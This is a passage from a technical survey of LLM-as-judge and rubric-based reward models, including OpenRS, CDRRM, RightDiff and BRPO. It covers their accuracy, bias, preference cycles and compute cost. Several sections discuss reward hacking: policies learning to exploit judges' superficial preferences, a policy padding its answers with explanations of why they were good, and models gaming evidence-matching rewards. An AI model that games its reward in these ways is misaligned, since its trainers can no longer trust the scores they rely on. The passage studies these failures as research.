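5. It compares the responses on each criterion.

For criterion k, the judge gives a score v_k from −2 to 2. A positive score means that response a is better, a negative one that b is better, and 0 that they are equal. Ordinary code, not the judge, then takes the weighted average:

s(y_a, y_b) = Σ_k w_k·v_k / Σ_k w_k

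For the two blue-sky answers, suppose the criteria have weights of 3 for the correct cause, 2 for the word limit and 1 for vocabulary. Answer A is much better on the cause (2), slightly worse on length (−1) and equal on vocabulary (0). The weighted average is (3·2 − 2·1 + 1·0)/6 = 0.67, which is positive, so A wins.

A rubric built strictly from differences should leave out vocabulary, and the score is then 4/5 = 0.8. A criterion with a score of 0 therefore shrinks the margin but cannot change the winner. Jia and colleagues consider the effect negligible because such scores are rare. It would matter more if they were common, since training uses the size of the score as well as its sign.

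If one response breaks a limit and the other doesn't, the veto requires the judge to give a score of 100 or −100, which outweighs any number of ordinary criteria. This sensibly stops good style from compensating for dangerous advice. But two vetoes can oppose each other. In the blue-sky example, B breaks a factual limit and A breaks an explicit word limit, so the scores are 100 and −100, and the average is (300 − 200 + 0)/6 = 16.7. Swapping the first two weights would make it −16.7, so the weights decide the verdict even though the vetoes make it look emphatic.

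### Testing each part of the procedure

Jia and colleagues removed parts of OpenRS one at a time, using Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, as the judge. Their benchmarks include JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE Preference, which consists of user votes from Chatbot Arena. They used only the Chinese part of PPE Preference, about 1,200 pairs. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

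| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE (Chinese) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| No separate list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| One response at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – | – |

The last row tests the argument most directly, because the judge still compares two responses but chooses its criteria without seeing them. Accuracy falls by 4.5 points on RewardBench 2 and 6.8 on PPE. It falls by only 1.8 and 1.7 points when the judge sees both responses but skips the list of differences. Most of the benefit on these two benchmarks therefore comes from reading the responses before choosing the criteria, although Jia and colleagues call structured difference analysis essential.

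Scoring one response at a time lowers performance by 3.3 points on average. This drop is weaker evidence about the criteria, because the pointwise version also cannot compare the responses directly. Direct comparison helped an early version of PaTaRM even with a fixed rubric. The drop was 6.1 points on PPE but 0.7 on JudgeBench. Seeing a second response seems to help most when the preference is subjective and least when an answer is either right or wrong.

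The meta-rubric affected accuracy at least as much as any of these changes. With the first draft of its principles and the same prompt, accuracy was 85.4 on RewardBench 2 and 74.6 on PPE, lower than the version that wrote its criteria from the prompt alone.

### OpenRS against scalar models

The best scalar model in the comparison, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.3 per cent, 5.1 points behind OpenRS. The OpenRS judge was almost 30 times larger, so a fairer comparison uses Qwen3-8B for both:

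| System built on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | PPE (Chinese) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| OpenRS | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |

OpenRS wins on average without training its judge, but it loses on two of the four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy on precise instructions was 26.9 per cent, against 49.1 for the scalar model. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the small judge's limited ability to verify detailed constraints, and a well-chosen criterion helps little if the judge cannot tell whether a response meets it.

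On the safety questions, Qwen3-8B scored 88.5 per cent as the OpenRS judge, compared with 41.1 per cent when it used its own prompt-specific rubrics in tests by Yue and colleagues. Reading the harmful responses may have helped, but the OpenRS prompt also tells the judge to set safety limits before comparing anything, and the two groups scored the benchmark differently.

The scoring affects all these results. OpenRS judges every pair in both orders and records "Same" if the two verdicts conflict. With Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, 15.1 per cent of judgments were "Same". If these counted as errors, accuracy could not exceed 84.9 per cent, yet the reported figure is 92.4. If each counted as half right, the judge would have had to be correct on practically all the remaining pairs. The accuracy figure most likely leaves the "Same" pairs out.

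In that case, the judge picked the better response in about 78 per cent of all RM-Bench pairs, and choosing at random for the ties would raise that to about 86 per cent. That still beats the scalar model, but by 3 points instead of 10. On PPE, where the 235-billion-parameter judge answered "Same" for 20.1 per cent of pairs, the same calculation gives about 76 per cent, below the best scalar model's 79.6. A scalar model almost never produces an exact tie, so it picks a response even in the hard cases. This problem affects comparisons among pairwise versions of OpenRS less, unless one version returns many more ties than another.

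Another weakness of PPE is that its corrected labels may favour judges that agree with the language models used to check them. Jia and colleagues checked the labels, which came from human votes, with several strong language models and human reviewers, and marked what they considered obvious errors. They had also adapted the meta-rubric to this kind of data, which added 1.4 points.

### OpenRS as a training reward

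To use OpenRS in reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues compare each response with another from its group and add the results of automatic checks:

R(x, y_i) = s(y_i, y_ref) + γ·Σ_c φ_c(y_i)

Here y_ref is the response used for comparison, and φ_c is 1 if y_i passes check c and −1 if it fails. The checks, weighted by the constant γ, cover properties that can be verified with a program or a known answer, such as length, format or a mathematical result. They also partly address the problem of shared faults, because a response that breaks a word limit loses points even if its competitor breaks it too.

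The vetoes could distort training at this stage if the scores of 100 and −100 enter the average unchanged, although the published formula allows only scores from −2 to 2. Suppose four responses have average scores of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −50, the last because of a veto. GRPO's scaling turns these into about 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the vetoed response but learns almost nothing about the differences among the other three.

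Jia and colleagues trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards, and tested the resulting models on five public benchmarks. IFEval and IFScale measure instruction following. EQ-Bench measures emotional understanding, JudgeMark-v2 measures the ability to judge creative writing, and Chinese SimpleQA measures factual knowledge.

| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
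|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| OpenRS, one response at a time | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| OpenRS, pairwise | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

The pairwise reward has the best average, and the two versions of OpenRS rank in the same order as on the benchmarks. But almost three quarters of the pairwise version's gain over the scalar model comes from JudgeMark-v2. Without JudgeMark-v2, the averages are 74.6 for the scalar model, 74.4 for pointwise OpenRS and 75.6 for the pairwise version. The remaining gain is mostly on IFScale, where the automatic checks of length and format may have helped if the scalar reward did not include them.

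The experiment covers one policy, an in-house model with 235 billion parameters, so researchers outside the company cannot repeat it exactly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing on other policies and languages.

The OpenRS paper also reports that the policy trained with OpenRS wrote with more emotion and took clearer positions, and suggests that this may be a new ability emerging from training. A simpler explanation is that the meta-rubric's criteria include empathy, vivid metaphors and unexpected angles, so a policy rewarded under it would be expected to write that way. A handful of sample texts is not enough to establish whether users prefer the result.

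### Criteria that justify a verdict

A judge that sees both responses may immediately prefer one and then write criteria to justify that preference. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their discussion of limitations. They argue that starting from the differences between the responses and calculating the total outside the model reduces the risk, but they do not claim to eliminate it.

In RubricBench, a judge noticed that a response lacked a required function and chose it anyway. An OpenRS judge cannot ignore its own scores in this way, because the result is calculated externally, but it still chooses which differences to list, how important to call them and how large a score to give. Suppose A is much better on one criterion and B is much better on another, so the scores are 2 and −2. A reader might find weights of either 3 and 2 or 2 and 3 reasonable, but the first pair gives a weighted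 average of 0.4, so A wins, and the second gives −0.4, so B wins.

A language model asked to list the differences between two responses before writing criteria can still choose criteria that favor the response it already prefers. It reads the prompt and both responses before it writes anything, so a preference can influence the list of differences as easily as the criteria. DeepSeek-GRM's critiques had a similar problem when some of its training examples revealed the best response.

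The objection also affects how to interpret the OpenRS ablation. A rubric written from the prompt alone restricts the judge, and a bad one can force a wrong verdict, whereas a rubric written after reading both responses can match whatever verdict the judge would have reached without it. Some of the 4.5 and 6.8 points might therefore come from removing a harmful restriction rather than from better criteria. The ablation doesn't test the same judge with no rubric, which would help separate the two explanations.

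People also sense which answer is better before they can say why, and a reason found afterwards may still be a good one. That might be enough for a developer who wants only the verdict, but written criteria are supposed to let people check the basis of a judgment. If a judge prefers a response for its length but cites its "thoroughness", a reader will miss the bias, while a policy trained on the verdicts can still learn to exploit it.

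### Criteria from a known winner

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), short for Contrast-Driven Rubric Reward Model, shows both the appeal and the danger of basing criteria on the differences between two responses. It starts from pairs in which one response is already labelled as preferred. A large language model first examines each response separately on the dimensions relevant to it, such as logic or safety, and quotes the passages that support its findings. The model then writes a short rubric that explains why the preferred response is better. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred response.

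They train a smaller model to write such rubrics. Its training loss is the negative log-probability of the rubric given the prompt and both responses. Unlike the rubrics of OpenRubrics, these are pair-specific, because the trained model evidently needs both responses as input. They nevertheless sometimes call the rubrics "instruction-specific" and write them as R(x).

An untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4 per cent on the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB without a rubric, and 85.8 with rubrics from this model. With rubrics from a writer trained without the separate analysis of each response, it averaged 79.0. Nearly all of that smaller gain was on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, those rubrics raised accuracy only from 74.7 to 75.0, while the full method reached 86.1. As with OpenRS, examining the responses before writing criteria helped, but the effect was much larger here, perhaps because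 the small judge had more room to improve.

Liu and colleagues also offer some evidence that long rubrics contain many criteria a comparison doesn't need. Most examples in an existing rubric dataset had at least seven criteria. Removing a few at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points. The removed criteria may have been irrelevant, or they may have overlapped with others in the same list.

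In one CDRRM example, the task is to write an executive summary of a company's website. The preferred response is a concise paragraph, and the rejected one is a long, formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B preferred the report and called it comprehensive. The first of the two rules CDRRM wrote requires a complete summary that is not cut off. This rule identifies a fault that Qwen3-8B had missed, and few people would think to include it before seeing the response.

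The other rule forbids headings and bullet points that the user did not request. The user didn't prohibit them either, and executive summaries often have them. This rule looks like a description of the winning response turned into a requirement. Neither rule covers whether the information about the company is true.

### Separating relevant differences from irrelevant ones

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this kind of justification in *RIGHTDIFF*. They accept that criteria should come from the differences between two responses, but argue that a reward model must also learn which differences should matter.

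The RightDiff model writes its evaluation in four parts. It lists up to six differences between the two responses, turns the relevant ones into a rubric, compares the responses on each criterion, and weighs the results to choose a winner. It must label every difference as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it makes the answer more or less useful, for example by changing a conclusion, breaking an explicit requirement or creating a safety problem. Length, style and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt specifies them.

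In the blue-sky example, answer A's extra length is material because the prompt sets a limit of 80 words. Without that limit, RightDiff should still mention the length but label it immaterial. This step is meant to keep the model from turning a superficial difference into a criterion. In the executive summary example, the rule against headings would fail this materiality test. RightDiff's instructions also require each firm rule to include a supporting quotation from the prompt, and nothing in that prompt supports a rule against headings.

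To create training examples, Chen and colleagues split the work among four separate prompts to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B:

1. The model reads both responses and lists their differences, with short quotations. It has to include points in favour of each response and may not say which is better.
2. It writes the rubric from the prompt and the list of differences, without access to the full responses.
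3. It reads the responses again and compares them on each criterion. It may not change the rubric.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

The researchers never show the larger model the correct preference label. Afterwards, they discard evaluations whose winner doesn't match the label and those whose quotations do not appear in the responses.

Hiding the responses at the second step makes it harder to write criteria around features that the list leaves out. But a model could often still work out which response is better, because the list describes what each one does and quotes up to 20 words from it. The model that chose the differences had also read everything, and a bias in that choice would carry over into the rubric. Requiring points in favor of both responses counteracts one form of bias, but when one response is simply worse, the model still has to find something to say for it.

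The barrier also exists only while the larger model prepares the examples. RightDiff learns to imitate rubrics written under that restriction, but the finished model reads both responses and writes all four parts in a single output.

### A reward for giving the right reasons

After this imitation stage, the researchers train RightDiff with GRPO. They worry that a reward based only on the verdict would encourage shortcuts, since a model that guesses correctly from length earns as much as one that finds the real fault. Their reward therefore multiplies two terms:

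R = R_out · R_align

R_out is 1 if the model chose the correct response and 0 otherwise. R_align measures how well the model's stated differences and criteria match a list of reference evidence. That list consists of the material differences and criteria from the larger model's evaluation of the same pair. With K items in the reference list,

R_align = (1/K)·Σ s_ij, added up over matched pairs (i, j)

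A separate language model, called the MetaJudge, scores how well claim i matches reference item j. This score, s_ij, ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. The MetaJudge also checks each claim against the responses, and a claim that misdescribes them receives no credit.

Because the scores are multiplied, the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong, however plausible the reasons, or if none of the reasons match. The multiplication also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every verdict is right, because the quality of the reasons usually still differs.

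A model could game R_align by listing every difference it can think of, or by writing one vague statement that fits several reference items. Two constraints are meant to prevent this:

- **A budget.** If the model makes M claims, only the first L = min(M, K) count.
- **One-to-one matching.** Each claim can match at most one reference item, and each reference item at most one claim. The calculation uses the set of matches with the highest total.

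Suppose the reference list has four items and the model makes six claims. Only the first four claims count. If their matches score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, R_align is 2.25/4 = 0.56. The reward is 0.56 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single vague claim can earn at most 1/4, even if it touches on all four items. Leaving out evidence also lowers the reward, because the formula divides by the length of the reference list, so two precise claims earn 2/4.

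### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The researchers trained versions of RightDiff from Qwen3-8B with different rewards. The "Unsupported" column in the table shows their measure of spurious correctness, meaning correct verdicts whose stated evidence does not match the reference. Lower values are better.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported (%) | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
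| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Verdict and evidence added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Full reward without the budget | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Full reward without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 points but almost doubled the rate of unsupported verdicts. Training with the full reward produced slightly higher accuracy and cut that rate to 5.1 per cent.

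The pattern was similar on pairs from HelpSteer3 where human annotators had agreed. The rate was 10.8 per cent after imitation. Verdict-only training raised it to 22.5 per cent, while the full reward lowered it to 4.6 per cent. An untrained model that followed the same output format had a rate of 27.6 per cent. Systems that rely on prompting alone may therefore have the same problem, since asking a model to list differences before judging did not ensure that it found the ones that mattered.

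Language models wrote the reference evidence, although Chen and colleagues describe it as human-verified in their introduction. Qwen3.5-397B produced it for training, and Qwen3.7-Max produced it for the HelpSteer3 test. The training evaluations were filtered by whether their final verdict matched the preference label, which does not establish that their reasons were the ones people had. The MetaJudge also comes from the Qwen family. A low rate of unsupported verdicts therefore means that RightDiff gives reasons like those of larger Qwen models.

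The full reward also trains the model directly to match such evidence, so some of its success on this measure is to be expected. The increase under verdict-only training is harder to dismiss, but it may simply reflect shorter lists. That model listed only 2.5 differences per pair, which gave it fewer chances to match the reference.

RM-Bench provides more independent evidence, since its labels don't depend on anyone's list of reasons. After verdict-only training, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent on RM-Bench but rose on RewardBench. One would expect this decline if the model had learned to rely on superficial cues such as style. With the full reward, RM-Bench accuracy was 4.3 points higher than with verdicts alone.

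The constraints against gaming worked as intended but had little effect on accuracy. Without the budget, the model listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, but its accuracy dropped by less than a point on both benchmarks. Removing one-to-one matching lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.6 points.

None of these measurements shows that the stated differences caused the verdict. A model could decide on some other basis and still learn to name the differences a larger model would name. A more direct test would be to delete or reverse an item in the list of differences, let the model continue from the edited list, and see whether its verdict changes.

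### RightDiff's accuracy and use in training

RightDiff's accuracy does not support the claim that it surpasses all open reward models. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.1 per cent on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench. PaTaRM, built from the same base model, scored 87.0 and 81.9 when it read both responses, and the untrained base model scored 90.4 and 86.1 with CDRRM's rubrics. RightDiff's published comparison includes neither system. Scalar models such as ArmoRM, which scored 90.4, also did better on RewardBench but worse on RM-Bench. RightDiff contributes more through its attempt to check the reasons behind a verdict than through its accuracy.

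The researchers also used RightDiff to choose preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization. The table shows win rates on two tests of open-ended answers, including AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
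| Skywork (scalar) | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM (prompt-specific rubrics) | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

RightDiff produced the best policy on every measure, by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard and 1.0 on the length-corrected score. The researchers also take these results as a sign that it avoids rewarding length, but the figures only weakly support that. Its policy gained 13.6 points on AlpacaEval before the length correction and 6.3 after it, a drop of more than half. The policy trained with Skywork, which writes no criteria and has no rule against rewarding length, lost slightly less of its gain.

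## Consistency, bias and cost when criteria differ between comparisons

A reward model that writes new criteria for each pair can judge every pair sensibly and still give verdicts that are inconsistent with one another. This hardly matters when choosing between two answers, but it matters in GRPO, where the update depends on how all the responses in a group compare.

### What a shared rubric guarantees

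Xie and colleagues note that if a judge scores every response to a prompt under the same criteria and weights, comparing the totals gives preferences. These preferences form a single ranking, as a scalar reward model's scores do, so even a judge that makes mistakes cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The criteria's weights also have to be the same across comparisons. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a rubric without stated trade-offs leaves some comparisons undecided, for example when one answer is more complete and the other more concise. A judge that applies such a rubric strictly should decline to pick a winner. If it picks one anyway, it has used its own weights, which may change for the next pair.

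Response-specific rubrics give each response one total, so they can't produce a cycle either. But the totals may measure different things, as with the two blue-sky answers. If A gets 7 out of 10 for length and B gets 7 for the truth of its explanation, they tie, although B's lost points may reflect a much worse fault. Converting both totals to the same scale doesn't help, because one rubric may be easier to satisfy. PaTaRM includes the same fixed criteria in every rubric, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

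With a pair-specific rubric, a response gets a separate result against each opponent and no overall score. These results can contradict one another even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### A cycle without any errors

The following example is invented for illustration. Three responses to one prompt have these scores:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
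| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the judge decides each pair on the criterion where the two responses' scores differ most. B scores two points higher than A on clarity, and their scores differ by one point on every other criterion, so B beats A. B and C differ most on brevity, where C scores higher, so C beats B. A and C differ most on accuracy, where A scores higher, so A beats C. These verdicts form a cycle, even though each uses correct scores and a reasonable criterion. With equal fixed weights, the three responses would tie.

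A judge with fixed criteria can still produce cycles if it only counts how many criteria each response wins. For example, A can beat B on accuracy and brevity, B can beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C can beat A on clarity and brevity. A consistent ranking therefore requires the judge to add up the sizes of the differences, using the same weights for every pair. OpenRS records the sizes of the differences, but its weights and criteria change with the pair.

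A cycle does little harm if the judge compares every pair and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. In the example, each response wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get 0.5, which matches their equal totals. A cycle does more harm when a training method uses only some of the comparisons.

### Cyclic verdicts and order effects in practice

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models produce inconsistent preferences in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges compared three models' responses to each AlpacaEval instruction in pairs, and the results were averaged over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5 per cent when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent. This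 is only slightly below the 25 per cent expected from coin flips, which produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) in two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons.

When Xu and colleagues averaged the preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Rankings based on win rates against a single baseline model still changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

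Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found inconsistent preferences in 10.8 per cent of samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. When they had these models rank three responses at a time, replacing one response reversed the preference between the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced response. The standard a model applies to two responses can apparently change with the other responses it is shown.

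The order in which a pair is shown also affects verdicts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. Five models kept the same verdict for 73 to 84 per cent of pairs, while Gemma-3-4B did so for only 22 and 34 per cent on the two sets. When Brocai and Becker counted verdicts that reversed with the order as ties, no model produced a strict cycle on either set. In most of the remaining inconsistencies, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

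Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs, where the true scores are similar, is mostly harmless. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the verdict on a pair whose true scores differ by Δ changes the log-probability of the data by exactly |Δ|, so reversing a close pair barely affects the fitted ranking. They found that consistency on widely separated pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for close pairs.

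This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for GRPO, where many pairs are close and the scaling can turn small reward differences into large differences in the update. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as tasks get harder.

### Whether changing criteria cause the cycles

None of these experiments isolates changing criteria as the cause. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) comes closest. It attributes inconsistent verdicts to "situational preference", a judge's failure to keep a stable standard across contexts. Having the judges write their own rubrics made them more consistent, which fits that explanation, but a rubric could also help by making a judge read more carefully.

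Tripathi and colleagues' rates were somewhat lower for instruction following (8.5 and 6.0 per cent) than overall, as expected if overall verdicts leave more room for criteria to shift. Similarly, in research on ranking search results, *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links inconsistent judgments to queries for which a document can be relevant in several ways.

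But judges also contradict themselves when the criterion stays the same. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average violation rates of 0.8 to 4.1 per cent for four judges on four separately named criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Between 33 and 67 per cent of documents had at least one violation. A judge may interpret "fluency" differently from one pair to the next, but random error could produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues found that a preference for one position accounts for only part of the inconsistency. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to reduce the problem by rewording the instructions, using six prompt templates, brought only limited improvement.

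A direct test of whether changing criteria causes cycles would have one judge compare every pair in a group under three conditions: a new rubric for each pair, a single rubric written from the prompt, and a rubric written for one pair but applied to all of them. If the first condition produced more cycles than the third, the changing criteria would be the likely cause, because both conditions use rubrics written in the same way. Jia and colleagues varied the source of the criteria in their OpenRS experiments, but they measured accuracy rather than cycles.

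### Distracting features

Showing a judge two responses together makes their differences more noticeable, including differences that should not matter. Tripathi and colleagues measured this by taking pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewriting the one the judge had originally rejected to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The instructions for rewriting were to leave the facts alone and not to correct errors. In pairwise evaluation, the judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35 per cent of the time. When it scored the answers separately on a scale of 1 to 7, its preference changed only about 9 per cent of the time.

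They also tested pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions being judged, so the correct verdict was a tie. When judges scored each response separately, the two scores were identical for 85 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

Part of this apparent robustness could be insensitivity. A judge that gave every response a 7 would never change its preference, but GRPO could learn nothing from its scores. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection with another test, in which one response broke at least one of three formatting instructions. Both the pairwise and pointwise methods usually identified the better response. After the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply when that response broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

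The MT-Bench experiment has no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the changed preferences may reflect real improvements in the writing. Its judges were open models that gave a verdict or score without first writing criteria, so the 35 per cent figure may not apply to a system like OpenRS or RightDiff, which is instructed to disregard superficial differences.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on deceptive pairs from LLMBar, where the worse response looks good but does not follow the instruction. The table gives agreement with human preferences in per cent.

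| Judge | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Deceptive, pointwise | Deceptive, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Pairwise evaluation did better on ordinary pairs and worse on deceptive ones. With GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the table, it gained 17.1 points on ordinary pairs and lost only 1.9 on deceptive ones, a much smaller loss than with the weakest judge.

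The large gain on ordinary pairs may be partly due to how the responses were scored. On MT-Bench, the pointwise judge gave whole-number scores, which could easily tie. On LLMBar, where the pointwise method did well, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This gave the method a finer scale and made exact ties rare.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the response it went on to choose. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 67.2 to 64.1 per cent. The analyses can be reused, so eight responses need only eight analyses, however many comparisons follow.

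These findings are compatible with the gains that OpenRS and PaTaRM made when they read both responses. Both systems improved even on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge. Explicit criteria, training or stronger judges may have protected them. But benchmark accuracy doesn't show how well either system would judge responses from a policy that could learn, over thousands of updates, which superficial features win comparisons.

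### The number of judgments

Scoring G responses separately takes G judgments, while comparing every pair takes G(G−1)/2. The table shows the counts for a group of 16, assuming one judgment covers the whole rubric and the judge sees each pair in only one order.

| Method | Rubrics to write | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-specific rubric, pointwise | 1 | 16 |
| Response-specific rubrics, pointwise | 16 | 16 |
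| Pair-specific rubrics, every pair | 120 | 120 |
| Pair-specific rubrics, one shared opponent | 15 | 15 |

Judging both orders doubles the number of comparisons. If a separate call writes each rubric, comparing all pairs in one order takes 240 calls in total. OpenRS avoids the extra calls by writing the criteria and comparing the responses in one output, but the judge still generates a new rubric for each comparison. A prompt-specific rubric can be reused for every pair of responses to the same prompt.

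Jia and colleagues ran the 235-billion-parameter OpenRS judge on 128 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and it handled about 10,000 requests at once. They report that training took only slightly longer than with a scalar reward model, because most of the judging took place while the policy was generating other responses. This overlap does not reduce the hardware the judge needs, whereas an 8-billion-parameter scalar model fits on one such GPU.

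Judging separate criteria under a shared rubric can be much faster. Xie and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict, from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whether a response meets a given criterion. With this classifier as the reward, GRPO raised a policy's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts as text, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. However, the classifier learned from GPT-4o's labels, including any systematic errors in them.

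### Comparing every response with one anchor

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons with an algorithm called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). It picks one response from the group at random as an anchor and compares the others with it, so a group of 16 needs 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats the anchor and −1 otherwise, and the policy update uses these rewards without further scaling. OpenRS uses the same approach, but with its weighted score as the reward instead of 1 or −1.

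The result depends on which response is the anchor. In the invented example, with A as the anchor, BRPO rewards B and penalises C; with B, it rewards C and penalises A; and with C, it rewards A and penalises B. These effects cancel out over many random draws, but each update to the policy depends on an arbitrary choice.

An anchor can be uninformative even when the verdicts are consistent. If it is the best response in the group, every other response gets −1, however much they differ in quality. Jia and colleagues therefore drop a prompt from the batch if the absolute value of the summed rewards, divided by the group size, exceeds 0.6. If a judge ranked 16 responses without errors or ties, this rule would reject about 40 per cent of the possible anchors, those near the top and bottom of the ranking. Generating responses that the policy never learns from therefore offsets some of the computation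 saved by making fewer comparisons.

Pair-specific rubrics also make scores hard to compare across responses. One response may score 0.8 against the anchor on criteria about accuracy, while another scores 0.5 against the same anchor on criteria about tone. The policy update still treats the first response as better, even though the two were judged on different criteria.

Jia and colleagues tested BRPO on Chinese creative writing. Their pairwise reward model agreed with preference labels less often than their scalar model did, 57.5 against 64.7 per cent on one test and 54.8 against 62.8 on another. But the policy trained with the pairwise model scored 3.84 on their own writing test, against 2.83 for a policy trained with the scalar model and GRPO. The scalar-trained policy began producing largely unreadable text and padded its answers with much longer explanations of why they were good.

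The experiment changed both the reward model and the training algorithm, so it can't show whether the anchor, the pairwise judgments or the written principles produced the advantage. The advantage was also much smaller when training started from a model that could already write well. In that case, human evaluators preferred the BRPO policy in 28 of 166 cases, the scalar-trained policy in 18 and neither in 120. The gap between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

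### MatrixReward

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, combine pairwise judgments with criteria that stay the same for the whole group. A language model writes three to five weighted criteria for each training prompt, using four existing answers as a guide. The policy then generates G new responses, and the judge compares every pair on every criterion. Each response i gets a win rate on each criterion k:

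M_ik = (wins + ½·ties) / (G − 1)

These win rates form a matrix with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. MatrixReward turns it into rewards in four steps:

1. It gives each criterion a weight based on the matrix, a_k ∝ σ_k·Σ_l (1 − ρ_kl), where the sum covers the other criteria. After rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1, σ_k is the standard deviation of column k and ρ_kl is its correlation with column l. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the responses well and does not duplicate the others.
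2. It mixes this weight with the criterion's original importance. A least-squares calculation sets the proportions for each group.
3. It divides each column of win rates by the square root of its sum of squares and multiplies it by the mixed weight. The highest values in the columns make up an ideal profile, and the lowest values make up a worst one.
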